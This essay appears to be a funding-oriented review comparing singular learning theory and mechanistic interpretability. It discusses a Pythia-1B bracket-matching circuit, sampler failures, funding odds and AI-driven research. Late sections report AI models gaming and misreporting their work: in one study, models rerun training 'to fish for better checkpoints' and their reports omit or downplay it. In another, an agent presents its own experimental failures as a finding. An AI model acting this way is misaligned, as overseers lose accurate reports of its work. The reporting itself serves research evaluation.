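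### Why this network is weak evidence about large ones

Modular addition is about as easy to explain as a learned task can be. The network has one skill to learn, researchers can check every possible input, and the solution uses known mathematics, so when Nanda and colleagues saw waves in the weights, they could recognize a trigonometric identity. A language model learns many skills at once, and for most of them nobody knows what the right algorithm would look like.

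Researchers also had to choose the conditions carefully. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) had to induce grokking on images, language and molecules, and they could also eliminate it from the arithmetic tasks. A grokking network typically sees the same few thousand examples thousands of times. Developers usually show a language model most of its training text only once or a few times, which leaves much less opportunity for a long gap between memorizing and generalizing. Even a correct explanation of that gap could therefore rarely apply.

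Success here also does little to distinguish the research programs, because all of them have had some. If methods that would fail on a large network also work on this one, a funder learns very little from a method's success. A failure would be more informative, since a method that can't handle modular addition is unlikely to handle Claude. Panickssery and Vaintrob concluded that similar techniques should be able to distinguish kinds of generalization in industrial networks. That is a large step from networks with at most 8,000 neurons, particularly because their estimates became noisier when training hadn't fully converged, and the training of large language models never fully converges.

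A model can learn something important while its test results stay the same for a long time, and a toy network is enough to show this. Nanda and colleagues' network built most of its circuit for addition between epochs 2,000 and 9,000, yet its answers to new sums were almost the same at both points.

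## Singular learning theory and interpretability applied to the same circuit in Pythia-1B

A language model trained on ordinary text is a harder test than modular addition. In *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (November 2026), Ethan Ji, Wei Wang and Yizhou Sun ran such a test on Pythia-1B. They first found a circuit using only mechanistic interpretability. Then they measured the shape of the loss around every component of the model and compared the two results across all of training.

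The researchers expected the two methods to agree. Interpretability researchers measure how much a model's predictions change when they remove a component, while SLT researchers measure how quickly the loss rises when the component's weights change slightly. Both effects should be large if the component does important work. SLT's measurements run automatically, so if the two methods agree, researchers could use SLT to notice when a new mechanism forms and do the slow work of circuit analysis only then.

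### Matching brackets

The model reads a string of nested brackets of four types and has to close them in the right order. After "( [ ] {", the only correct closing bracket is "}", because "{" is the most recent bracket still open. A programmer would solve this with a stack, adding each opening bracket to the top of a pile and removing it when it is closed. The next closing bracket must always match the one on top. This algorithm specifies what the model should keep track of at each point, so researchers can check whether it does.

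When the next token is a closing bracket, Pythia-1B's top prediction is right only 59.5% of the time. In 77% of its errors, it predicts an opening bracket, which is usually legal there too. Among the four closing brackets, it ranks the right one first 86% of the time, so it has learned much of the rule for which bracket to close.

The model has 16 layers. Each has eight attention heads and one MLP (here, the part of a layer that processes each position separately), for a total of 144 components. Ji and colleagues switched off each component in turn. They also restored components to a disabled model until it recovered 80% of its preference for the right closing bracket over a wrong one. After further tests of what each component reads and writes, they assigned 26 components to five stages:

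1. The first layer's MLP and eight heads encode the current bracket.
2. The MLPs of the next five layers and three heads update a record of the open brackets.
3. Five heads in later layers read which type needs closing.
4. One MLP converts that type into the matching closing bracket.
5. The last three MLPs shape the final prediction, mostly by pushing against the right answer.

The record of open brackets takes up 24 directions in the model's activity. Removing those directions from the second-stage components cut accuracy on new strings from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing random sets of 24 directions left it between 58% and 63%. This is strong evidence that the model uses the record. The explanation is incomplete, though, because the model retained only 76% of its preference for the right bracket when the team kept just the directions it could name.

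### Fisher information and the LLC

Ji and colleagues measured the geometry by changing one component's weights and calculating how far the model's predictions moved from the original ones. As the loss, they used the KL divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The unchanged network is always at a minimum of this loss, even in the middle of training, because its distance from its own current predictions is zero. The drawback is that the result shows how tightly the model's current behavior constrains the weights, whether or not that behavior is correct.

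Near the trained weights, this loss rises like a parabola in most directions. Moving a distance u in a direction with curvature μ raises it by about ½μu². The Fisher information, from classical statistics, describes the curvatures in all directions. The sum of these curvatures, called the Fisher trace, measures how sharply the loss rises on average.

If the loss were exactly a parabola in every direction, the LLC estimate would be

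estimated λ = ½ [Tμ₁/(1 + Tμ₁) + Tμ₂/(1 + Tμ₂) + …]

where T = nβ/γ compares how strongly the loss restrains the sampler with how strongly the sampler is pulled back to its starting point. Suppose a component has three directions:

| Curvature, μ | Contribution at T = 0.01 | Contribution at T = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.500 |
| 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.495 |
| 0.001 | 0.000005 | 0.250 |

When T is small, the estimate is proportional to the Fisher trace, so the direction with the largest curvature dominates. When T is large, every direction with a curvature well above 1/T adds about one half, so the estimate is roughly half the number of constrained directions. Doubling the largest curvature from 10 to 20 raises the small-T estimate by about 80% but barely changes the large-T estimate.

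None of this requires SLT. The theory would add something where the loss is not a parabola, as with w⁴, which has a λ of 1/4 instead of 1/2. The team calculated the estimate twice for the same altered weights, once with the real loss and once with the parabola alone, to measure the effect of the loss's departure from a parabola. It also calculated the spread of curvatures for all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints (saved copies of the model) from the start of training to step 143,000.

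### How well the two agree

At the final checkpoint, ranking the components by estimated LLC gave roughly the same order as ranking them by the effect of switching them off, with a rank correlation of 0.64 (1 would mean identical orders, and 0 no relation). The correlation was 0.80 among the MLPs and 0.51 among the attention heads. The team made the LLC estimates at a small T, where they were almost interchangeable with the Fisher trace, so the result really shows that causal effects agree with ordinary curvature.

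The correlation fell to 0.16 on brackets in natural text and was slightly negative among heads alone. The natural-text sample had only 177 closing brackets, compared with 5,493 in the artificial strings, and the team had identified the circuit on artificial strings. But the circuit matters in natural text, where removing the record of open brackets lowered accuracy from 83.6% to 58.2%.

The correlations also depend on the units used to measure changes to the weights. For the figures above, Ji and colleagues scaled each change to the typical size of the weights in the same matrix. When they gave every weight changes of the same absolute size, the correlations rose to 0.86 on artificial strings and 0.56 on natural text. The λ in Watanabe's theorem doesn't depend on the units, because changing them alters only the constant in the volume formula, not the exponent. These estimates are therefore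 not yet close to that λ.

To compare timing, the team correlated changes in each component's Fisher trace between neighboring checkpoints with changes in the effect of removing that component. After adjusting for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step, they found a median correlation of 0.51, with positive correlations for 97% of components. However, most of this agreement reflected changes shared across the model, since the result was still 0.50 when the team replaced each component's removal effects with the model-wide median.

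A component's Fisher trace can change while its own weights stay the same. The team attributed only about a fifth of the changes to the component's own weights. The rest came from earlier layers, which alter the component's input, and later layers, which alter how the model uses its output.

The count of constrained directions, measured at a T of one million, was more specific to each component. Its changes correlated at 0.40 with changes in the component's own causal effect, but only at 0.13 with the median record. For the 26 circuit components, however, the correlation with causal effect was 0.09, compared with 0.47 for the others. Ji and colleagues explain that circuit components grow stronger along directions that are already constrained, like the direction whose curvature doubled in the example. This is a serious weakness in a monitoring tool, because the circuit components are the most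 important ones to monitor.

Another measurement did much better. The team multiplied a component's whole output by a number slightly above or below 1 and measured the curvature of the loss along that single direction. Changes in this curvature had a correlation of 0.97 with changes in the effect of removing the component, and once the team accounted for the curvature, the Fisher trace had almost no remaining association with the removal effect. The close agreement is unsurprising, because scaling a component down slightly is a small step towards removing it. Interpretability researchers could use this measurement without SLT.

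Both programs had trouble with components that can replace one another. At step 32,000, removing all eight first-layer heads lowered the model's preference for the right bracket by 2.80, but the effects of removing them one at a time added up to only 0.08. The sum of the heads' Fisher traces followed the sum of the individual effects rather than the joint effect.

An LLC estimate for the whole group should reveal some of this overlap, because it counts each direction once even if several heads share it. At the end of training, the group's estimate was 5.8% below the sum of the separate estimates, as the theory predicts. But at step 32,000, when the heads compensated for one another much more, the gap was only about 2%. The size of the gap is therefore a poor guide to how much the heads can compensate for one another.

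### Does the LLC add anything to curvature?

In this experiment, the LLC estimate added almost nothing to what curvature already showed, as long as the changes to the weights were small enough to preserve the model's predictions. When the changes were 2.5% of the typical weight size, the average loss matched the parabola to within 0.04%. At a T of 10,000, the part of the LLC estimate beyond curvature was typically 0.032% of the total. The rest of the estimate is half the "effective number of parameters" that David MacKay described in 1992 in work on Bayesian neural networks.

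The LLC and the average curvature also moved together during grokking. If researchers value the LLC mainly as an instrument, as Murfet suggested they could, it has to be more useful than curvature, which they can calculate without a sampler.

This result is consistent with Watanabe's theorem, which concerns the limit as the tolerance shrinks to zero. If a component had 1,000 constrained directions and were completely free in all the others, the estimate would rise to 500 as T increased and stop there, and researchers could read off λ. In Pythia-1B the estimate never leveled off, because there were always more directions with slightly smaller curvatures. It rose about fourfold when T went from 100,000 to one million, and faster still at larger values, so no value in this range is a natural choice for λ.

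Studying components separately can also hide the structure that SLT describes. Ji and colleagues give the example of an output a + b − ab, with a and b both starting at 1. Setting either one to zero leaves the output at 1, but setting both to zero makes it 0. Changing one while the other stays at 1 has no effect, so each appears free when studied alone. If a and b change by u and v, the squared error is u²v². This error is zero along two crossing lines, u = 0 and v = 0, which gives a λ of 1/2 and a multiplicity of 2, even though the curvature at the starting point is zero.

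The team looked for such interactions in 43 pairs of circuit components. They measured how changing one component alters the model's response to the other, excluding everything the Fisher information already captures. Over training, this measure correlated at 0.14 to 0.16 with the extra effect of removing both components together, compared with 0.05 for control pairs. The relationship is weak, but it appeared in three new sets of strings. This suggests that geometry beyond curvature is more informative about groups than about single components. However, the measure is not an LLC estimate, and calculating it does not require a sampler.

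### How far the sampler moves the weights

Ji and colleagues got these results by restricting the changes to a region where the model's predictions stayed nearly the same. SLT researchers normally use SGLD, the noisy version of training, without this restriction. SGLD left the region when the team applied it to Pythia-1B.

Each SGLD step adds random noise, and the total movement grows with the square root of the number of steps. With a step size of 0.000025 and 160 steps, each weight in an attention head moves by about √(0.000025 × 160), or 0.063, which is more than twice the size of a typical weight in the model. In direct tests at four checkpoints on six sets of weights, one of which was the whole model, the median movement was 4.8 times the size of a typical weight. At the final checkpoint, applying SGLD to the whole model raised its loss on closing brackets from 1.38 to an average of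 10.56. Guessing uniformly among all 50,304 tokens would give a loss of 10.83, so the sampler had destroyed nearly all of the model's ability to do the task.

These runs used a very low nβ of 1.77, so the team tried again with standard settings from SLT researchers' software and an nβ of 636, the value that Watanabe's theorem suggests for this much data. The weights still moved by about three times their typical size, and all 48 runs left the region. The sampler had in effect trained the model further on the test strings, so most estimates were negative, which is impossible for λ. A pull of about 700,000 would keep the weights from moving more than 5% of their typical size, but the loss would then have almost no influence on the samples, which would be little more than random noise around the trained weights.

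An estimate made this far from the trained weights can still follow training, for an uninteresting reason. If the sampler ruins the model every time, the average loss it finds is roughly constant, and the LLC estimate becomes

estimated λ ≈ nβ × (constant − current loss)

This rises whenever the model improves. For the whole of Pythia-1B, the estimate had a correlation of 0.99 with the negative of the loss.

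The estimates for single components were more informative. Over training, they correlated with how well a simple probe could read the distance to the latest unclosed bracket from the model's activations (0.46 after adjustment), while none of the local measurements did. But the estimates did not track the probe's changes from one checkpoint to the next, so they wouldn't have shown when the ability was forming. A sampler that leaves the neighborhood may be useful, but it doesn't measure the local quantity in the theorem.

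It is unclear how far the problem extends to earlier SLT results. Hoogland and colleagues found their stages in a model about 300 times smaller, and SGLD did give fairly accurate values for deep linear networks. Hitchcock and colleagues, who work within SLT, cite earlier tests as validation that the sampler recovers information about local geometry. In *Structural Inference*, however, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025) call sampling quality the main limitation of their method and say that the effect of its settings is still poorly understood. One way to find out with little compute would be to repeat the experiment on the three-million-parameter model and record how far the sampler moves the weights. If the stages are still visible when the weights move only slightly, the original interpretation holds.

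### Finding known circuits with susceptibilities

Baker and colleagues asked instead whether SLT's methods could find a circuit that researchers already knew about. They estimated susceptibilities in the three-million-parameter model, perturbing one attention head at a time. If changes to a head that raise the model's overall loss also raise its loss on a particular token, the head probably helps to predict that token. If they lower the loss on that token, the head probably works against predicting it. The team repeated this for all 16 heads and many tokens, then looked for groups of heads that responded alike.

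The strongest pattern accounted for 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. It was nearly the same for every head and mainly separated the beginnings of words from the ends. The second pattern separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the other 11 in all four independently trained versions of the model. A third pattern picked out five heads, including three that earlier experiments had linked to matching brackets.

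The second result is good evidence that susceptibilities can recover a real circuit, but the pattern accounted for only 1.8% of the variation in the first layer and 0.4% in the second. The researchers could recognize it because they already knew which heads to expect. In an unfamiliar model, they would have to decide which of many weak patterns to investigate.

Hitchcock and colleagues similarly compared susceptibilities with a known ability. They trained a transformer to predict the motion of particles in a box, and one of its susceptibilities changed sign at about the time the model learned to handle collisions.

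Many of the 510 clusters that *Towards Spectroscopy* found in Pythia-14M reflect what a token does in its context. For example, an asterisk that means multiplication is in a different cluster from one that marks italics, and several letters used as variables after a multiplication sign share a cluster. *Towards Spectroscopy* also compared the clusters with sparse autoencoder (SAE) features, counting a match when one feature was unusually active on at least 80% of a cluster's examples. About half the clusters had a match, and most of the matching features were specific, active on fewer than 5% of examples from other clusters.

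The researchers caution against overinterpreting the match rate, because a token can activate several SAE features but belongs to only one cluster. The SAEs also came from a different model, Pythia-70M. Because SAEs can score well even on random networks, agreement with them is weaker evidence than agreement with a circuit that researchers have tested by intervention.

The same paper includes a check relevant to the sampler problem, which repeats the analysis with plain random noise around the trained weights instead of SGLD samples. This gave 288 clusters instead of 510, they were smaller on average, and the method could no longer distinguish opening from closing quotation marks. So the loss influenced the original samples, unlike in the extreme case where the sampler returns only noise. But noise alone still produced more than half as many clusters, and the check doesn't establish that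 the samples stayed close to the trained weights. The pull in this experiment was only 300, which by itself would let each weight move by about 0.06.

The method also found fewer clusters in larger models. It found between 241 and 358 clusters in each of the five models with 31 million to 1.4 billion parameters, and most of the patterns had already appeared in Pythia-14M. Larger models have presumably learned more, so the researchers suspect that the number fell because sampling and measuring distances become harder as the number of dimensions grows. Running the method on one model took up to 40 Nvidia H200 processors for as long as five days.

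In most of this work, researchers used interpretability to establish the answer, then tested whether SLT matched it. The best example of SLT helping interpretability is still the circuit for multi-word phrases that George Wang and colleagues found in the three-million-parameter model. The nearest equivalent in Pythia-1B is the group of eight first-layer heads. At the final checkpoint, SGLD ranked all eight among the top 23 of the 144 components, but by then removing the heads one at a time would also have revealed most of their joint effect.

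## Where the cases differ: odds, time, talent and payoff

Singular learning theory (SLT) and mechanistic interpretability often identified the same components in Pythia-1B, but the two programs have very different histories. The table compares all five programs. In it, "first practical use" means the first time people applied a program to a problem they already wanted to solve, such as choosing a learning rate or checking a model before release.

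| Program | First result | First practical use | Years between | Limit relied on | Skills needed | Main way to fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular learning theory | Watanabe's theorems, early 2000s; stages in a language model, 2024 | Reducing a reward model's bias toward style, 2026 | Over 20 from the theorems, 2 from the experiments | Infinite data | Geometry and statistics, plus experiments on trained models | Estimates don't measure what the theorems describe, or add nothing to simpler measures |
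| Mechanistic interpretability | Superposition, 2022 | Audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5, 2025 | 3 | None | Designing and running interventions on large models | Convincing explanations turn out to be wrong or incomplete |
| Infinite-width theory | Neural tangent kernel, 2018 | Transfer of learning rates, 2022 | 4 | Infinite width | Probability theory, plus training runs at several sizes | It improves training without revealing what a network learned |
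| Training dynamics | Exact solution for linear networks, 2013 | None among the results in that case | At least 13 | Steps of size zero | Differential equations and matrix algebra | Solvable networks differ too much from real ones |
| Empirical science of training | Scaling law, 2020 | Choosing the sizes of large models, by 2022 | 2 or fewer | None | Planning and running many comparable experiments | A new training method makes old measurements misleading |

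How long each field has taken depends heavily on where we start counting. Watanabe wasn't trying to explain language models, so the two years since the first SLT experiments on them are a better guide to SLT's current speed than the two decades before. Interpretability would also look much slower if we counted from the 1990s research on sparse coding.

The practical uses also differ in value. Companies benefited from the audit and from learning-rate transfer, but reweighting the training data barely changed the reward model's overall score.

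The programs also differ in how much has to go right. An interpretability audit needs one experiment to work on one model. For SLT to achieve its main goal, SGD has to favor roughly the solutions that the Bayesian posterior favors, researchers have to be able to estimate λ in large models, and λ has to provide information that ordinary curvature doesn't. If each condition had an independent 30% chance of holding, the chance of all three would be 2.7%. The experiments on Pythia-1B were discouraging about the last two. Smaller successes, such as the reweighting, need fewer conditions.

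### Who can do the work

Timaeus hires people to work on SLT without requiring expertise in algebraic geometry, which is rare. When it advertised for scientists and engineers in spring 2026, it wanted some familiarity with its own research but not in-depth knowledge of SLT. An engineering job it advertised in 2025 required a bachelor's degree in physics, mathematics, computer science or machine learning. The duties included scaling experiments up to models with about 100 billion parameters.

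MATS, a training program that pairs new AI safety researchers with mentors, has an SLT group led by Murfet and Hoogland. Its applicants for experimental work need research experience, possibly in another field, and machine learning skills at least at the level of ARENA, an engineering course for people entering AI safety. Applicants for theoretical work need research experience in a field such as mathematics, theoretical physics or theoretical computer science. By default, the mentors look for publications as evidence of research ability. Applicants who pass the first round do some background reading on SLT.

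People in these two pools would otherwise be doing different work. Many research mathematicians work on problems unrelated to AI, as Murfet did at the University of Melbourne until early 2025, so a grant that recruits one may add a person to AI safety. An engineer who can run experiments on large language models could also work on interpretability or scaling laws, or at an AI company. If Timaeus hires that engineer away from another safety team, the field gains much less. Competition for such people may be one reason Timaeus raised the top of its advertised pay range from $140,000 in 2025 to $200,000 in spring 2026, though the higher figure includes a 25% bonus for working at one of its hubs.

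Recruiting only mathematicians would not be enough, because most of the projects at MATS combine theory and experiment. With the sampling problem in Pythia-1B, for example, a pure mathematician might not think to measure how far the sampler moved the weights, and an engineer might not realize that moving them far makes the estimate irrelevant to Watanabe's theorem. The supply of experienced supervisors also limits growth. Scholars typically work in small teams led by a mentor and meet individually with a mentor every two weeks.

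### When the long shot wins

Funders can't get exact odds from the table, but they can work out which odds would change their decision. Suppose bet A, perhaps a tool for auditing models, has a 60% chance of producing a gain of 1 within two years. Bet B, perhaps a theory that lets developers choose what structure a model learns, has a 3% chance of producing a gain of 50 in ten years. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones.

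If dangerous AI is at least two years away, A is worth 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. B would be worth 0.03 × 50 = 1.5 if ten years were certain to remain. If the chance of that is p, B is worth 1.5p, which is more than 0.6 only when p exceeds 0.4. A funder who puts p at 0.5 should therefore prefer B, and one who puts it at 0.2 should prefer A, even if they agree about everything else.

The answer is also very sensitive to B's chance of success:

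| B's chance of success | B wins if p exceeds |
|---|---|
| 1% | Never |
| 2% | 0.6 |
| 3% | 0.4 |
| 6% | 0.2 |
| 12% | 0.1 |

Few people could say confidently whether a research program has a 2% or a 6% chance of success, yet this difference can decide which program gets funded. The gain of 50 is just as uncertain, and doubling it has the same effect as doubling the chance of success. The calculation is therefore more useful for finding out why two funders disagree than for deciding which is right.

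### Why a funder may support both

If p is 0.2, B is worth 0.3, half as much as A. Funders usually support the best projects and people first, so the hundredth grant to A would probably do less good than the first. The totals alone therefore don't justify giving A all the money.

Suppose instead that returns are logarithmic, meaning that each doubling of a program's budget adds the same amount of value. If a share x of the money goes to A and the rest goes to B, the total value is

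0.6 log x + 0.3 log(1 − x) + constant

The best split is the one at which another dollar would do equal good in either program:

0.6/x = 0.3/(1 − x)

This gives x = 2/3, so two thirds should go to A and one third to B. With $9 million, the funder would give $6 million to A and $3 million to B.

The best split also depends on what other funders have given. If they had already given A $30 million and B nothing, all $9 million should go to B. Even after B had received the whole $9 million, another million would add about 0.03 to B's value (0.3/9), compared with about 0.02 to A's (0.6/30).

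The logarithm unrealistically makes the first dollar given to a program infinitely valuable, so any bet with the slightest chance of success would get some money. Murfet gave Filan a reason to doubt this for theory in particular. He said people get out of experiments roughly what they put in, whereas a theorist may solve one problem and find that many other things become clear. If B needs $5 million before it can produce anything, $3 million on its own is wasted, and a small funder should either find partners or give everything to A.

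The comparison with steam engines also supports funding both kinds of work. *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety* (Hoogland, 2025) describes a boiler explosion that killed ten people on a steamboat in Norwich in 1817. A parliamentary committee recommended wrought iron, safety valves and pressure tests, none of which required a theory of heat. It also saw a need for longer-term research, and a deeper understanding came about 20 to 50 years later. Hoogland uses the story to argue for theory, but it supports taking practical safety measures while the theory is being developed equally well.

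### What AI researchers change

So far the example has assumed that people do the research. In 2026, AI systems did some of the hardest mathematics in the world. An OpenAI system proved a major result about Yang–Mills theory, part of the foundation of particle physics. The written proof is 1,147 pages long. It also has a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and physicists appointed by OpenAI have affirmed it (Linford, 2026, *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work*). Anthropic's newest model built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours (Linford, 2026, *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust*). In October, OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts at once, all produced by an internal model.

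AI is also doing more of the research on AI. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes ways to track this. Anthropic estimates that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of a task from a high-level instruction while a person supervised. Claude did none of the measured work entirely on its own. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, the estimate covers about 15,000 tasks sampled from internal records. Claude investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate Claude model rated how automated it was, so errors that Claude models share could affect the figure.

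METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) after 11 weeks of investigation. According to Lorica's summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI assistance. The speedup factor could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on the analysis. Outsiders can't examine most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it.

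Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, tested models on its own work and got less impressive results. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six leading models met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas and struggled to pick out the key findings. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes an example from an October test. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment that allowed other models too little text for their answers, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about the models' abilities.

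These results are compatible. Leading a task under supervision doesn't require a new idea, and a mathematical conjecture has a clear standard of success. An AI system can therefore save researchers a lot of work while people still decide what to study and what the results mean.

Suppose AI labor cuts bet B's ten years to five, and the chance that dangerous AI is at least five years away is 0.45. B is then worth 1.5 × 0.45, or about 0.68, slightly more than A. But the same labor also brings dangerous AI closer. If AI development doubles in speed too, the next five years will contain the progress expected in ten, and B's chance of finishing in time falls back to 0.2. AI labor therefore favors slow research only if it speeds up that research more than it speeds up AI development as a whole.

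It also reduces the value of doing some work now. A proof that takes a mathematician a year is a poor use of a grant if a model could produce it in a day next year. Deciding which theorems would matter, or building test networks whose true circuits are known, should keep its value longer, because future AIs that do research will also need clear targets.

### Cheap proofs and cheap experiments

If AI is better at mathematics than at other research, it should help theory more than it helps interpretability. There is some evidence that AI is better at mathematics. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) reports that the model scored a record 170 on Epoch's mathematics index but 164 on its software index, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. Proofs also have the advantage that, if a computer can check them, nobody needs to trust the system that wrote them.

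SLT has plenty of suitable problems, such as finding exact values of λ, and MATS's list of possible projects includes proving that sampling methods converge. The most valuable theorems would probably replace the unspecified constant in Watanabe's formula with a bound on the error at a given number of examples. Such proofs tend to be long and tedious, which matters much less if a machine writes them.

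However, a computer checks only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. Proving a theorem that assumes independent examples and Bayesian learning doesn't show that it applies to a language model trained with SGD. Someone has to find a statement that is both provable and relevant, and AI seems to be worse at choosing problems than at solving them. *测试揭示 AI 科研能力分化* (杨, 2026) reports on a blind test in political economy that used Jim Snyder's published research as the human standard. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra won 93% of the comparisons on how to design a study. No OpenAI model won even half of the comparisons on which questions were worth studying, and only Claude Fable 5.1 clearly beat the human standard on them. The test wasn't in mathematics, but the same weakness there would limit how much SLT gains from proofs becoming easier to produce.

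Interpretability researchers could use AI to run and check experiments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models reproduced the results of published papers about 20% of the time on one benchmark in 2024 and had essentially mastered the benchmark 15 months later. But *复现论文，10 个模型集体“翻车”！PaperBenchX 找到了 AI 科研的卡点* (黄, 2026) reports that ten models did badly on PaperBenchX, a newer test of the same kind.

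*A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (Maier, 2026) describes a larger experiment that is close to the daily work of interpretability. For 12 weeks, 936 AI agents did research under 35 human laboratories, mostly by training or examining open language models with up to 14 billion parameters. The agents checked results reliably when they ran the code, but they had few new ideas. Good checkers would be very useful in interpretability, where promising results have often failed to hold up when compared with a simple baseline.

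Agents are less reliable when they report on their own work. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 hours of processor time each to invent a training method as good as one in a paper that neither had seen. The better attempt achieved 15% of the paper's improvement after an adjustment for its slower training, and it seems to have copied existing methods. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score. Fable 5's notes described the reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints," but its report mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's report left them out.

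This is a particular danger for interpretability, which fails mainly by producing explanations that are convincing but wrong. AI labor could produce such explanations faster than people can check them. Researchers guard against such errors by testing whether a method finds just as much in a random network. This tests the hypothesis that there is nothing to find. In *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science* (Evans, 2026), 6,749 scientists rated ideas that language models had generated from the scientists' own papers. No model proposed a hypothesis of this kind without being asked. The study covered biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. The problem looks fixable, because people can always instruct an agent to include the control. The cost of hardware is harder to avoid, because AI researchers need processors even if their labor is free.

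Easier proofs do favor theory to some extent, but SLT gains less than its mathematical character suggests, because researchers will have to settle its biggest uncertainties, about SGD and the samplers, largely by experiment. AI labor helps most with work that a computer can score automatically, and every research program has some. The Alignment Research Center's contest is a good example from theory, because anyone can compare an estimate of a network's average output with the true value. In interpretability, an agent can test a proposed circuit by switching parts off and checking for the predicted effect.

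### Results that also speed up AI

If bet A also helped people build dangerous AI sooner, and the expected harm was 0.4, A's value would fall from 0.6 to 0.2. B would then be the better bet whenever p exceeded about 0.13.

Scaling laws and learning-rate transfer are the clearest cases, because both help companies get a better model from the same computing power. The experiments on emergent misalignment are near the other extreme, since they reveal a danger to developers without making models more capable. Interpretability falls in between, because an audit doesn't make a model more capable, but a better understanding of the model's parts can lead to better designs.

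SLT's best practical results involve choosing training data, which can make a model safer or more capable. When Hitchcock and colleagues used susceptibilities to choose examples for a small transformer, it learned its task faster. Hoogland goes further and says that "alignment techniques are capability techniques." Predicting the next word of internet text makes a model more capable, and the same procedure applied to examples of good behavior makes it safer. Reinforcement learning likewise improves a model's mathematics when it rewards correct answers and its behavior when it rewards what people prefer. Hoogland argues that alignment depends on understanding data. But if so, a successful theory of data would help anyone who trains models, whatever their aims.

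In 2024, Filan asked Murfet whether SLT might do as much to cause a disaster as to prevent one. Murfet said he had discussed this at length with colleagues but was still very uncertain, and that his answer could look foolish within six months. He and his colleagues tried to choose research directions that would help alignment enough to justify any contribution to capabilities, but he had no systematic way to judge which ones would.

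Murfet's main argument depends on whether AI progress will stall. If it stalls at a barrier that only better theory can remove, SLT could remove it, and Murfet said he would then have to reconsider the work. If ordinary engineering is enough to reach dangerous AI, SLT adds little to the danger. Murfet thought that capabilities had so far advanced with essentially no theory, but that alignment might well need some. If he is right on both counts, theory helps safety more than capabilities. He added that it would be embarrassing to face disaster and then learn that fairly few people could have prevented it by thinking hard for a few years.

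AI has kept improving quickly since then, which fits the more reassuring possibility. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. At this pace, SLT is less likely to do harm but more likely to arrive too late, which lowers p.

Murfet's argument is also mostly about whether AI progress needs theory, but a theoretical result can speed up progress even if it isn't needed. He gave his answer before the work on patterning. Better data saved a lot of computing power in Patel and Han's experiments, so a general method for choosing data could be valuable to companies. Some SLT projects carry less of this risk, such as those MATS lists on removing particular knowledge from a model and on predicting what fraction of harmful code in the training data leads to emergent misalignment. A funder worried about speeding up AI could fund those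 projects but not general tools for selecting data.

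## Why funders and researchers allocate differently

Funders and researchers put far more money and labor into mechanistic interpretability than into singular learning theory (SLT), partly because they disagree about the odds of success, the time left and the value of theory. The gap also depends on which research has paying customers and which researchers have access to the internals of large models.

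### Who pays for what

Timaeus had eight people working on SLT and around $2.5 million for 2025. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has raised about 80 times as much in two rounds of investment. Goodfire's *Announcing Our $50M Series A to Advance AI Interpretability Research* lists Anthropic among the investors in the first round. *Understanding, Learning From, and Designing AI* announced the second, which raised $150 million at a $1.25 billion valuation.

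Investors can hope for a return because some customers will pay to understand their models. Goodfire reports that it halved a language model's hallucinations (false statements presented as fact) by using interpretability during training. It also found a new class of biomarkers for Alzheimer's disease by examining an AI model trained on biological data. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out that businesses avoid AI in high-stakes work partly because nobody can fully set limits on its behavior, and that the law requires mortgage lenders to be able to explain their decisions. Estimates of the local learning coefficient (LLC) have no comparable buyers yet, although companies might eventually pay for SLT's methods of choosing training data.

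Demand for interpretability became more urgent in the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's staff were investigating how the company's AI had caused security breaches. According to The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, Sam Altman and other OpenAI leaders spoke with Goodfire several times and considered a price at least four times its earlier valuation. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* adds that Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work. The talks are good evidence that a large company would pay a lot to debug its models, but poor evidence that interpretability needs charitable grants. They may even be a reason to give those grants to something else.

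Staff numbers also seem lopsided. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025), a survey of the field's research agendas, estimates in its entry *Reverse engineering* that 100 to 200 full-time staff work on taking networks apart. That is 12 to 25 times the staff of Timaeus. The comparison is very rough, because the upper estimate is twice the lower one, the count depends on whether training linear probes is considered reverse engineering, and the Timaeus figure leaves out people who study SLT at universities. Company budgets are even harder to estimate. The survey lists £1.3 billion in explicit spending for all of Google DeepMind in 2024, but notes that this leaves out most of the spending, such as computing power for Gemini.

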